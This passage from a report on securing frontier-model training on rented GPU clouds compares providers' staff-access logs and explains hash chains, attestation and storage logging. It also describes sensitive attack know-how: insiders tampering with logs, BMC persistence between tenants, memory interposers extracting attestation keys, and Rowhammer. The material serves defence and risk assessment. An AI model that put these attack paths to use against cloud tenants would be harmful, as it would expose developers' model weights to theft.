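Oracle's comparable product, Operator Access Control, lets customers approve access by Oracle staff and receive logs of the commands those staff run. Oracle built it for its Exadata database machines, mainly those installed at customers' own sites, so it may not cover the GPU servers that Oracle rents out.

Nebius's nearest equivalent is the "Nebius" service account in its audit log, which gives a tenant some notice of access afterwards but no chance to refuse it. Crusoe's audit log documentation does not describe any record of staff access. It is unclear whether Lambda gives customers such a record. A developer considering any of these providers should ask whether it will receive records of staff logins to its GPU servers and storage, and should get the answer in the contract.

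The table compares the four systems that the providers describe in detail.

| | Google Access Transparency and Access Approval | Azure Customer Lockbox | CoreWeave Support Access Management | AWS staff actions in EKS audit logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Transparency on, Approval off | Off; needs an Azure support plan | Off; customer asks support to enable it | Off; customer enables audit logs |
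| Compute covered | Virtual machines, Kubernetes, TPUs | Virtual machines, Kubernetes | Kubernetes clusters and their physical servers | Kubernetes control plane |
| Storage covered | Object storage, disks and shared file systems | Azure Storage and Elastic SAN | None listed | None |
| Customer approval | Optional | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Record of what staff did | Action type and resource | Not described | Commands and Kubernetes requests | Requests to the cluster's API server |
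| Delay | "Near real time" | Not stated for log entries | Real time for approvals, up to 24 hours for commands | Not stated |
| Main gaps | Automated systems, secret legal access | Emergencies, incidental exposure, legal demands | BMCs, DPUs and storage backends not listed | GPU servers and storage |

### Approval does not show what happened next

A customer that approves a request learns who wants access, to what and why, but not what the person did afterwards unless another record covers the session. Azure Customer Lockbox's record ends at the approval. Google's log shows the type of action and the resource, and CoreWeave's session logs show the commands. Session records matter because an insider who plans to steal model weights can wait for a real fault and steal them during access granted for a legitimate request.

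The approver is also in a poor position to refuse. A fault may have stopped a training run on thousands of GPUs, and the developer pays for them while they sit idle. CoreWeave's request may arrive in the middle of the night, and the approver has two hours to decide, usually without enough information to tell whether root access is necessary. Most approvers will probably say yes, and they will usually be right to. The protection then depends on someone reading the session log later.

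Even watching a session live is weak protection if the person watching does not understand it. The clearest public example is Microsoft's use of "digital escorts", which the journalist Renee Dudley described for ProPublica in July 2025. Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. They were not allowed to work on the systems directly, so escorts in the United States with security clearances entered the commands the engineers gave them.

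Dudley reported that many of the escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the arrangement told her that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious, the escort would have no idea. Days after the article appeared, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China to support the department's cloud systems. The article showed that supervision was poor, but it did not establish that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data.

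Unlike those escorts, a developer that reads CoreWeave's session logs can take its time and can give the log to somebody who knows how the servers should behave. But it may face the same problem with scripts. A list of commands can include a script's name without its contents, and the engineer may have deleted the file before logging out. The developer could reduce this risk by asking CoreWeave for any scripts before approving the session, though CoreWeave's documentation does not offer this.

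### Why an intruder would want to change the record

An intruder with a stolen staff account may not need to alter the logs. A plausible reason and a real ticket number may make the access look routine, or the intruder may use a system that the staff-access record does not cover. The intruder has more reason to tamper with the logs when an action would stand out, such as opening a checkpoint without a support case.

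Someone could also interfere with the record at several points. Software on a server or gateway has to detect the access, create an entry and send it to a central store, and the provider then has to show the entry to the right customer. Somebody with root access to the server might stop the software before it creates the entry. An administrator of the central store might delete the entry or change the resource name in it. A fault could have a similar effect.

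Google Cloud (2020) said that highly privileged employees "continue to pose a unique risk", referring to people who hold or obtain permissions that let them act without oversight or justification. It described reviews, alerts and separate security teams as ways to limit what one such person could do. These measures make tampering harder, but customers cannot observe them in operation.

Forwarding protects CoreWeave's approval records from later deletion, but its session logs are less protected because they stay with CoreWeave until the customer requests them. A developer that wants to rely on these logs should request each one soon after the session ends, while it still remembers what the engineer was supposed to fix.

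### Hash chains and their limit

Cryptographers have worked for decades on logs that reveal whether their entries were later changed. The usual starting point is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, even a tiny change in the data gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same value.

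In a hash chain, the logging system calculates a new value for each entry from that entry and the previous value. If H is the hash function, eᵢ the entry and hᵢ₋₁ the previous value, the new value is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

The last value therefore depends on every entry before it. A tenant that saves this one value can check the whole log later by repeating the calculation.

A toy version starts with the value 1. For each entry, it multiplies the previous value by 10, adds the entry's number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. For example, an engineer might log in to a storage server (entry 12), copy a checkpoint (entry 45) and log out (entry 30).

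- After the login, the value is 10 × 1 + 12 = 22.
- After the copy, 10 × 22 + 45 = 265, which leaves a remainder of 71.
- After the logout, 10 × 71 + 30 = 740, which leaves a remainder of 61.

The provider sends the tenant the final value, 61. Suppose the engineer now wants to hide the copy. The engineer could delete entry 45 or replace it with entry 5, which stands for a routine disk test. The engineer could also have kept the logging system from recording the copy.

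| What happened | Entries in the log | Recalculated value | Value the tenant saved | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the log | 12, 45, 30 | 61 | 61 | Match |
| The engineer changed the copy to a disk test | 12, 5, 30 | 49 | 61 | Mismatch |
| The engineer deleted the copy | 12, 30 | 56 | 61 | Mismatch |
| The copy never entered the log | 12, 30 | 56 | 56 | Match |

The last two logs contain the same entries. The tenant catches the deletion because it had already saved 61. If the provider never logs the copy, it calculates 56 from the start, the tenant saves 56, and the check succeeds. A hash chain can therefore reveal changes to the list of entries, but not whether the list was complete.

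Anyone could defeat the toy rule. An engineer who changed entry 45 to 5 could also change the last entry to 42, and the final value would again be 61. A cryptographic hash function makes such substitutions impractical. The hash function does not help if the tenant never saved a value, because the engineer could then change an entry and recalculate everything after it.

AWS CloudTrail customers can choose to receive a signed digest file every hour. It contains hashes of recent log files and a link to the previous digest, which customers can use to check whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since delivery. Google's signatures on Access Approval requests similarly let customers check the requests they receive. Neither method can reveal access that was never recorded.

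*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect log entries written before an intruder takes over a machine. The system derives a new secret key for each entry from the previous key, then deletes the previous key. An intruder who seizes the machine at noon finds only the current key and cannot forge replacements for the morning's entries without detection, but can still stop logging or write false entries from noon onwards.

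### Public logs that make an entry necessary

A simple hash chain is cumbersome for a log with millions of entries, because checking one entry may mean working through much of the rest. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) arranged the hashes in a tree instead. They estimated that, for a log of 80 million events, a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a particular event was in the log, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

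The design also assumes that the log's operator may be dishonest. Independent auditors collect the operator's signed summaries and ask for proof that each new summary extends the earlier ones. If auditors compare the summaries they have received, they can also catch an operator that shows one customer a different version of the log than it shows others.

The web already depends on logs of this kind. Browsers use digital certificates to check that they have reached the real website, but the companies that issue certificates can make mistakes or be hacked. *Certificate Transparency*, a 2013 specification by Laurie, Langley and Kasper, describes public logs that anyone can submit certificates to. A website's owner can search these logs for certificates they never requested. Chrome and Safari refuse most certificates that lack signed evidence of submission to such logs, so an attacker gains little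 by keeping a fraudulent certificate out of them.

This partly solves the problem of missing entries, because whatever is being logged does not work without an entry. A GPU cloud could do the same for staff access. Its gateway could open a session only after a log outside the provider's control returned a signed receipt, and each tenant could monitor that log for its own machines. The public entries could contain only hashes, so that outsiders would not learn which customers had problems. None of the four providers describes such a system for staff access.

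It would also work only for access that has to pass through the gateway. An engineer with a direct route to a storage server would not need the receipt, and neither would malicious code already running on that server.

### Accountable virtual machines

In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010) tried to make a computer accountable for everything it does, even on hardware that someone else controls. They ran a program inside a virtual machine and recorded in a hash-chained log every outside input that could affect it, such as incoming messages and the exact timing of interrupts. The machine also attached a signed summary of the log to each message it sent, which gave recipients evidence of what the log contained at that moment.

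To check the machine, an auditor first compares its log with those summaries, then replays the recorded inputs on a trusted copy of the software. The replay should produce the same outgoing messages in the same order. If it doesn't, either the software or the machine beneath it did not behave as agreed, and the auditor can show the log to a third party as proof.

The researchers tested their prototype on the multiplayer game Counter-Strike, whose players often cheat by modifying the software on their own computers. The prototype could detect all 26 cheats they examined. The game's frame rate was about 13% lower than on a computer without the recording system.

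The approach could in principle help a cloud customer catch a provider that changed the results of a computation, but it is much less useful against theft. If a malicious hypervisor copies the model weights from memory and sends them out through its own network connection, the training program still receives the same inputs and sends the same messages, so the replay matches and the auditor doesn't detect the theft.

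Training would also be much harder to replay than a game. The 2010 prototype supported one virtual processor, while a large training run uses thousands of GPUs at once, and small differences in the order of their calculations can change the results. The developer would have to record those differences as well, then rent similar hardware again for the replay.

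## Evidence about hypervisors, hosts and firmware

Unless a developer replays a whole training run, it has to look for tampering in whatever evidence it gets about the machines. Most of that evidence exists to help with repairs, because hardware fails often in large runs. Nanos and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with only 47 of those interruptions planned.

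CoreWeave's dashboards show tenants health metrics for each server, including readings that NVIDIA's standard monitoring software leaves out, such as those from certain temperature sensors that help diagnose failing thermal paste. CoreWeave also tracks XIDs, the numbered codes that NVIDIA's driver produces for GPU errors, and similar codes for the switches that connect GPUs. If several servers attached to one switch port have errors at once, CoreWeave's software attributes the errors to the switch. It attributes them to a server or its cables if they follow the server after a technician moves it.

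A tenant may also be able to identify the hardware. On bare metal, an administrator can normally read the serial numbers of the server and its GPUs from the operating system and keep a list. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies most of these details, so they are weaker evidence. A changed serial number would show that the tenant had received a different server, but not what firmware was on it.

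Health data could help expose an intruder who had to restart a server to alter its firmware, because the tenant would see the server disappear from the cluster for a few minutes. But Meta's run had almost eight unplanned interruptions a day, so one more would hardly have stood out.

### What an investigator would ask for

Someone investigating a suspected intrusion would want to know who logged in to the host, what they ran and whether it read the tenant's memory. They would also want a history of BMC sessions, firmware changes and DPU administration. The table compares this list with what the providers document about their audit logs and staff-access records.

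| Evidence | What it could reveal | What tenants can get |
|---|---|---|
| Logins to the hypervisor or host | Who had administrative access, and when | CoreWeave's session logs for servers under its Kubernetes clusters, if enabled; Google's log of targeted access to customer data |
| Processes and memory access on the host | Whether a program read the tenant's code or weights | Commands in CoreWeave's session logs; no record of memory access described |
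| BMC sessions | Remote restarts, changes of boot disk, console use | No session record described; some very large CoreWeave tenants can reach their own machines' BMCs |
| Firmware changes | Altered or outdated firmware | No history described; attestation can give a snapshot on some machines |
| DPU administration | Changes to network rules, copied traffic | No record described |

CoreWeave may record more about its engineers' sessions than it promises to customers. Its customer documentation mentions only commands, but according to Nanos and colleagues, the session logs capture system calls, which are the requests a running program makes to the operating system. A tenant could use those records to work out what an engineer's script did, even if the engineer had deleted the script.

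The provider may have no record of memory access, because a processor reads memory billions of times a second and no practical log could list every read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that on an ordinary GPU server, administrators of the host can also freely read the GPU's memory and change its control settings over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. Without a log of individual reads, an investigator would look for the program that did the reading. On a host that the provider runs, only the provider's records would show that program.

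### Removing access instead of reporting it

AWS tries to make such access impossible. Its Nitro System underlies every type of machine that its rental service, EC2, has introduced since early 2018. The system has three main parts. Nitro cards handle networking, storage and management separately from the server's main processors. A security chip protects the server's firmware from unauthorised changes. The third part is a hypervisor that AWS has deliberately kept small.

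AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's machine or read data on encrypted disks. Employees doing maintenance, including those with the highest privileges, can only use a limited set of administrative APIs. As a result, AWS engineers can't examine a rare fault on the server where it happened and have to reproduce it with the customer, at the customer's request, on separate debugging hardware. This inconvenience makes the claim somewhat more believable, since a general login for staff would have avoided it.

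Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists seven claims about these hosts:

- Provider employees have no way to log in to the host.
- No administrative API can reach customer content there.
- Employees cannot read customer content on the server's own disks or on encrypted network disks.
- Employees cannot read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
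- Administrative APIs always check the caller's identity and permissions.
- AWS always logs access to those APIs.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

The storage and network claims cover encrypted data, so they don't help a customer who chooses an unencrypted network disk. The software claim shifts much of the risk to AWS's release process. Liguori, an AWS vice president, says AWS can update the hypervisor in the background without affecting customers. A tenant would probably not notice a harmful update, as with Google's small hypervisor upgrades.

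### What NCC Group reviewed

According to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), AWS hired NCC Group, which also reviewed EKS, in late 2022 to assess the design behind these seven claims. The consultants did the review in early 2023 and concluded that the design fully supported all of them.

*Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of the full report, covers the administrative APIs, how AWS develops and deploys them, and what its system administrators and other employees can do. Redford and Kuan also looked for any other route into the hosts and found that the design had none. They did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, the software on those cards or physical security.

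The consultants relied mostly on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, along with design documents and shared screens. They read AWS's internal documents on an AWS system and made no copies. AWS had blacked out parts of one document, which described how it distributes Nitro software. The consultants did not examine the implementation in detail or test anything themselves.

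Redford and Kuan describe how the APIs limit a malicious administrator. Each administrator receives a short-lived token that works only for particular tasks and machines. Quotas limit how many systems one person can affect. The aim is that someone who misuses the APIs can do only about as much harm as a minor hardware failure, for example by interrupting some machines without reading their contents.

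The consultants warn that they cannot guarantee that AWS's statements were correct or that AWS had built the system as designed. Their findings also cover the system only as it was during the review, not after later changes. Liguori's statement that the report "validates" the seven claims is too strong, because the consultants found only that a system built to this design would support them. That finding is still useful, since a flaw in the design would have undermined the claims however carefully AWS had written the code.

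Tenants do not appear to receive the administrative API logs. According to Redford and Kuan, AWS records every attempt to use the APIs, including failed ones, in a dedicated stream of CloudWatch, its monitoring service. AWS's Nitro developers created and manage the stream, and AWS monitors it continuously for suspicious activity. Customers use CloudWatch for their own logs, but neither AWS nor the consultants describe any way for them to read this stream. A developer with a filtered copy could check each maintenance action on its hosts against AWS's notices.

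Nitro therefore leaves a tenant with very little to monitor. If the design works as AWS describes, an employee with a legitimate account can't read a training job's memory, so the tenant doesn't need a record of such reads. But the tenant has no independent record that would expose someone who got around the design or put malicious code through the release process. Tenants also have no independent record of who enters the data centre. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that AWS logs and audits its employees' entries to data centres, but doesn't mention sharing those records with customers.

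### What bare metal gives back

On bare metal, a tenant does not have to trust the provider's hypervisor. A tenant that installs its own operating system can log everything from that level upward, load its own GPU drivers, and reinstall whenever it wants.

The tenant still cannot see the BMC. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium showed how an attacker could rent a server and tamper with its BMC before the next tenant received it. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* explains that the attacker could alter the BMC's firmware or create an extra user account. If the provider wiped the disk but didn't reinstall the BMC's firmware, either change could survive and let the attacker use the BMC during the next tenant's rental.

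In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's widely used BMC software that let attackers bypass the login remotely. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, the first BMC flaw on that list. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells firmware monitoring, which CoreWeave uses, but the CISA listing is independent evidence that the danger is real.

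CoreWeave blocks access to the BMC from a server's operating system, which also stops a tenant from reading the BMC's event log that way. According to Nanos and colleagues, CoreWeave restarts each server over the network into a clean state after repairs and before a new tenant uses it. They don't say whether that process reinstalls the BMC's firmware.

### DPUs in host-trusted and zero-trust modes

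A DPU's settings determine how much a bare-metal tenant can do to it. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes for its BlueField DPUs, which CoreWeave uses.

In NIC mode the card works as an ordinary network adapter, and on the BlueField-3 its processor cores are inactive. In DPU mode those cores run the card's operating system and control all network traffic to and from the server. A virtual switch on the card determines how to handle each new connection and can then let the card's hardware forward the rest of that connection's traffic. At startup, the server has no network access until the card has loaded its rules.

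NVIDIA calls both of these modes "host-trusted" because an administrator of the main server can also manage the card, including updating its firmware or switching its mode. A provider would be unwise to use either mode with a tenant it did not trust. In zero-trust mode, the card's cores still control the traffic, but the server's administrator can't manage the card. Only someone with access to those cores or the BMC can.

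Zero-trust mode can also take information away from the tenant. According to NVIDIA, it can block the server's access to the card's hardware counters and tracing functions, which could otherwise help a tenant investigate odd network behaviour. The tenant may still be able to find out which mode the card is in by running NVIDIA's configuration tool on the server as an administrator, since a "read-only" marker beside the setting indicates zero trust. However, the marker is based on what the card reports, so it's poor evidence if somebody has altered the card's firmware.

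Wiping a server's disks does not wipe its DPU, which keeps its operating system and firmware in its own storage. If a provider erases every disk and installs a new copy of Linux, the DPU still starts its old system, loads its old rules and carries the new system's traffic. To clean the DPU, the provider has to reinstall its software separately, through its own management connection or another interface that is still open. A tenant cannot do this from the server if the DPU is in zero-trust mode and the provider has blocked the relevant interfaces. The tenant then has to rely on the provider to configure the DPU properly, which some neoclouds had failed to do in 2026, and to clean it between tenants.

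### How attestation works

Attestation can give a tenant evidence about firmware that does not depend on the provider's word, because the manufacturer certifies the key that signs the evidence. A full check has five steps.

1. The machine measures each component before running it. The measurement is a hash, and the chip chains the hashes like the entries in a tamper-evident log. If cᵢ is the next component and mᵢ₋₁ is the value so far, the new value is mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(cᵢ)).
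2. The tenant sends the machine a fresh random number n, called a nonce. This prevents a compromised machine from reusing an old report that it produced before the compromise.
3. The hardware signs the final measurement and the nonce together. If K is the secret signing key, the signature is s = Sign_K(m, n).
4. The tenant verifies the signature and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. It also follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the manufacturer's root certificate, and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
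5. The tenant compares m with a list of reference values for software it accepts.

The toy hash rule for the engineer's log entries, which keeps remainders after division by 97, works here too. With a starting value of 1, firmware 20, boot loader 31 and operating-system kernel 52 give the values 30, 40 and 64. Replacing boot loader 31 with 32 changes the final value to 74. The signature on 74 can still be valid, because the hardware correctly measured the altered software. The tenant detects the change only in the last step, when it doesn't find 74 in its reference list.

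A tenant can calculate reference values for an operating system it built. It usually needs to get the values for firmware from the manufacturer or the provider, and it may be unable to inspect the software that produced them.

Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave uses firmware attestation and measured startup to check its servers before placing work on them. They don't say whether tenants receive the signed attestation reports. If CoreWeave checks the reports itself and tells the tenant only that a server passed, the tenant is still relying on CoreWeave.

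A confidential virtual machine lets the tenant check for itself what the machine contained when it started. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and it produces a signed report about those initial contents. The two main versions for servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that a security processor inside each AMD chip signs the reports with a key unique to that chip. AMD's certificates confirm that the key is genuine. Intel's reports can be traced to Intel's root certificate. Because the manufacturer vouches for the key in both cases, a provider can't create a valid report just by editing a log.

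### How an NVIDIA GPU proves its firmware

A confidential virtual machine alone doesn't protect data in the GPU. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data that pass between them, and the GPU blocks the host from reading its protected memory.

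Gu and colleagues reconstructed the attestation process from NVIDIA's partly open software, its patents and their own experiments. NVIDIA gives each GPU a secret identity key during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign the attestation report. The firmware therefore affects both the signing key and the contents of the report.

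A verifier program inside the tenant's virtual machine first collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It then checks the certificate chain and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether any certificate has been revoked.

Next the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's firmware. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of the measurements expected for those versions and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the tenant can put the GPU into its "ready" state and start work.

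The design assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and BMC, and may install other firmware on the GPU. That covers much of what a malicious employee could do remotely. The design does not stop the provider from switching the machine off.

Gu and colleagues tested these protections on an H100. Their program read through the GPU's 16-megabyte control area, as a malicious host might. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, the figure fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. The researchers asked NVIDIA what those fields do, because the company publishes no documentation for them.

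They also found that the GPU and its driver encrypt the contents of commands but leave most of the metadata readable. A malicious host could follow the status of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. The duration of large memory transfers could reveal their size. These leaks reveal information about activity but do not directly expose model weights. But the researchers could not fully assess the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, because parts of it are closed.

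### From one GPU to a training cluster

Early versions of this technology were poorly suited to large training runs, which need many GPUs. When Gu and colleagues ran their tests, their server had eight H100s but could use only one in confidential mode.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell system that also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The tenant checks one report from the Intel processor and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after the certificates and reports pass. Model weights then remain protected in the processor, in GPU memory and on the connections between them.

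The next step is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to provide confidential computing across a whole rack. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its partners would offer the system from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises performance close to what customers would get without encryption. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI among the clouds adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. A developer would still have to ask whether the cluster it wants to rent supports confidential computing.

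A frontier training run on 16,000 GPUs would fill about 220 of these racks, and data would also have to move between them. A talk description from the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) mentions NVIDIA's solution for multiple machines and says that attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system is a challenge. The developer's software would have to check every machine at the start and then every replacement, which could mean several new checks a day at the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run.

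Frontier developers prefer to rent bare metal, but NVIDIA's system needs a confidential virtual machine, so they would have to run their own hypervisor to use it. That could be worthwhile, because the confidential virtual machine would protect its contents from the BMC and from altered host software. It would also bring back some of the complexity they rented bare metal to avoid.

VentureBeat suggests that customers can verify their providers cryptographically instead of trusting them through contracts. This is partly true for the hardware and software covered by the attestation reports, but customers still have to rely on contracts for everything else.

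### What a valid report leaves out

The tenant can't tell from the processor and GPU reports whether anyone has altered the DPU, the BMC or the storage servers. The design treats those parts as untrusted and relies on encryption to keep them from reading protected data. That works only while the data stay inside the protected area or leave it encrypted. Gu and colleagues explain that a confidential virtual machine has to encrypt network and disk traffic in software before passing it to those devices. If the training program writes an unencrypted checkpoint to a shared file system, the DPU and the storage servers can read it, and both attestation reports will still be valid.

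The management hardware is also becoming more powerful. StorageReview describes a system called ASTRA on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU that provides a single control point for setting up, isolating and operating large AI clusters. That should help careful providers apply the same rules everywhere. An intruder who took over that control point could presumably affect many tenants at once, and a GPU report alone would not reveal the takeover.

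Another limit is that a launch measurement describes only the software that the machine loaded at launch. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the tenant's operating system and changes a running program in memory, the measurement stays the same. A new report with a fresh nonce would prove that the hardware had just signed it, but it might still contain the old measurement. The tenant needs ordinary security monitoring inside the virtual machine to find such changes.

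A match with NVIDIA's reference values shows that the GPU has firmware NVIDIA approved, but that firmware may still have flaws. Most of it is closed, so outsiders have limited means to check. An attestation report also does not list the employees who handled the machine or show whether somebody installed different firmware the day before and then restored the original.

### Attacks with physical access

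Attestation also depends on the signing keys staying secret. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could compromise that secrecy. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, as the attacks are called, each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. SecurityWeek reported that the first two worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, which newer servers use.

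TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the same data at the same memory address encrypts to the same result until the key changes. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and uses repeated patterns to recover secrets. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same memory location. Fixing the shared weakness would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor.

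TEE.fail extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still had trusted status, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. It also used extracted keys to bypass NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads without it. Somebody with a stolen key could sign a report for an unprotected machine. A tenant would then verify the signature, find the expected measurements and send its model weights to that machine.

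Intel (2025) replied that it still considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. AMD also published an advisory, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe its internal connections.

*TEE Anchor* points out that closely guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, because somebody has to install the interposer. This gives a developer good reason to worry less about outsiders, but it is less reassuring about the provider's own technicians, who replace memory modules as part of their job. The tenant might see the server go offline while a technician installed the interposer, but the outage would look much like any other repair.

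Some attacks reported in 2026 need no physical access. Some use Rowhammer, in which a program reads memory so intensively that nearby bits change. Eclypsium describes a 2025 version that reduced an AI model's accuracy from 80% to below 1% on an NVIDIA A6000. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which can slow the GPU. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers a more serious result, in which a program on an RTX 3060 graphics card gained root access to the host. These cards use a different type of memory from the H100, so the results don't show that the same attacks work on the GPUs in large training clusters.

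The more serious result for attestation is in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then extracted the secret from which it derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could probably sign reports that list newer firmware than the machine is running. A developer can reduce the risk by refusing reports from Milan processors, even if the signature is valid and the firmware appears up to date.

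## Storage access and the evidence from encryption keys

Confidential computing protects model weights only while they stay inside the processor, the GPU or the encrypted connections between them. But a training program also has to save checkpoints so that a crash doesn't wipe out the whole run. Checkpoints can remain for months on disks that the provider runs, where an intruder could copy one without needing access to the GPU server.

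A model the size of Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, which the training program might save as 1,000 files of 810 megabytes. A full checkpoint is larger because it also holds the training algorithm's running values. Each GPU normally copies its share into the server's main memory, and the server sends it through the network card or DPU to the storage backend. Only the tenant's own software logs these steps. Once the files arrive, what gets recorded depends on the type of storage.

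### Three places to keep a checkpoint

An object store, such as Amazon S3 or Google's Cloud Storage, keeps each file as an object that programs fetch with an API request, so the provider can log every read. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* (2024), CloudTrail can record who read an object in that storage class and when. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers have to turn on this logging and pay extra for it, as with other data-plane events.

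According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, customers can attach up to four labels, such as the name of a training job, to a storage request, and Google copies them into the log entry. A developer could label every legitimate read of a checkpoint and set an alert for unlabeled reads. The alert would catch an intruder who used stolen credentials without adding a label, but not one who had seen the labels and copied them.

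A storage administrator who reads the disks directly would probably not appear in either company's log. Google's Access Transparency log should still show a targeted read, but it excludes automated systems, which presumably include the jobs that replicate and back up objects. Google Cloud's audit log also omits changes made by some automation that the customer sets up, such as lifecycle rules, which can delete old objects, and Autoclass, which moves objects between price tiers.

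A parallel file system spreads data across many servers so that thousands of GPUs can read it at once. AWS and Google both sell managed versions of Lustre, a widely used open-source parallel file system. A GPU server mounts the file system and opens files as if they were on its own disk, without an API request for each read. Google Cloud's *Audit logging* lists the Lustre operations that produce log entries, which include creating or deleting a file system and importing or exporting data, but not reading a file from a server that has mounted the file system.

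Google also says that five operations on "mirrors" of a Lustre file system produce no audit entries, including the one that creates a mirror. If a mirror is a copy of the files, as the name suggests, a developer should ask Google how to find out whether someone has made one.

AWS gives Lustre customers API logs, performance metrics, and optional logs of errors and warnings from data transfers to or from linked storage. AWS's *Monitoring Amazon FSx for Lustre file systems* describes no log of individual file reads. AWS offers file-access auditing for its Windows file system, so such a log is possible in principle, though a training cluster would produce far more entries than an office would.

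The metrics could still help a little. Every minute, AWS publishes how many bytes clients read and how many the file servers sent over the network, so a tenant could look for a large amount of outgoing data that no client had read. But a copy taken from the disks beneath the servers might not count as network traffic, and AWS may publish no metrics during maintenance. If an intruder connected as an ordinary client, their reads would be counted with the normal ones. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster would reload its checkpoint more than eight times a day, so one extra read could easily go unnoticed.

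A network volume is a virtual disk that the provider attaches to a server over the network. The provider's storage service receives requests that identify blocks by number, not by file. The account audit log can show that someone attached the volume or requested a snapshot. Only the tenant's operating system can record which program opened which file.

| Location | Read through the tenant's interface | Read by a storage administrator | Replication or backup |
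|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the GPU server | Tenant's own logs only | No log of memory reads described | Not normally applicable |
| Object store | AWS, Google Cloud and Nebius log it if the tenant turns this on; CoreWeave's logs have limited availability | Google's Access Transparency log, if targeted | Provider's internal jobs usually missing from access logs; key-use log may show them |
| Managed Lustre | No log of file reads described | Google's Access Transparency log, if targeted | Google logs exports but not operations on mirrors |
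| Network volume | Attachment in the audit log; file reads only in the tenant's operating system | Google's Access Transparency log, if targeted | Snapshots requested through the API; internal copies not described |

### Neoclouds and their storage suppliers

Nebius comes closest to the hyperscalers in logging object storage, since its data-plane events cover reads and writes. Nebius also lists its key management service and data transfers between buckets among the services in its audit log. The list does not name its shared file system separately, so a tenant should check whether the log records anything about that file system beyond its creation and deletion.

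Many neoclouds run storage software from another company. Saturn Cloud's *GPU Cloud Comparison Report* lists VAST, WEKA and DDN at CoreWeave, and VAST at Lambda and Voltage Park. Saturn Cloud sells software that runs on these clouds, so its list is only a starting point. For example, it lists Lightbits as Crusoe's storage technology, but Crusoe names VAST as the backend for shared files on its managed clusters.

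The storage software may well be able to log file reads, but this helps tenants only if the neocloud turns logging on and gives each tenant its own entries. A developer should also ask whether the storage supplier's support engineers have access, because the neocloud's record of its own staff may not include them. In 2026, researchers found faults in how some neoclouds separated tenants' storage, so a developer should also ask whether the log would show another tenant opening its files.

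Saturn Cloud also reported that Crusoe had no object store of its own and that customers could run their own using MinIO, which is open source. A customer who does this controls the read log, but Crusoe still controls the underlying disks.

### How envelope encryption works

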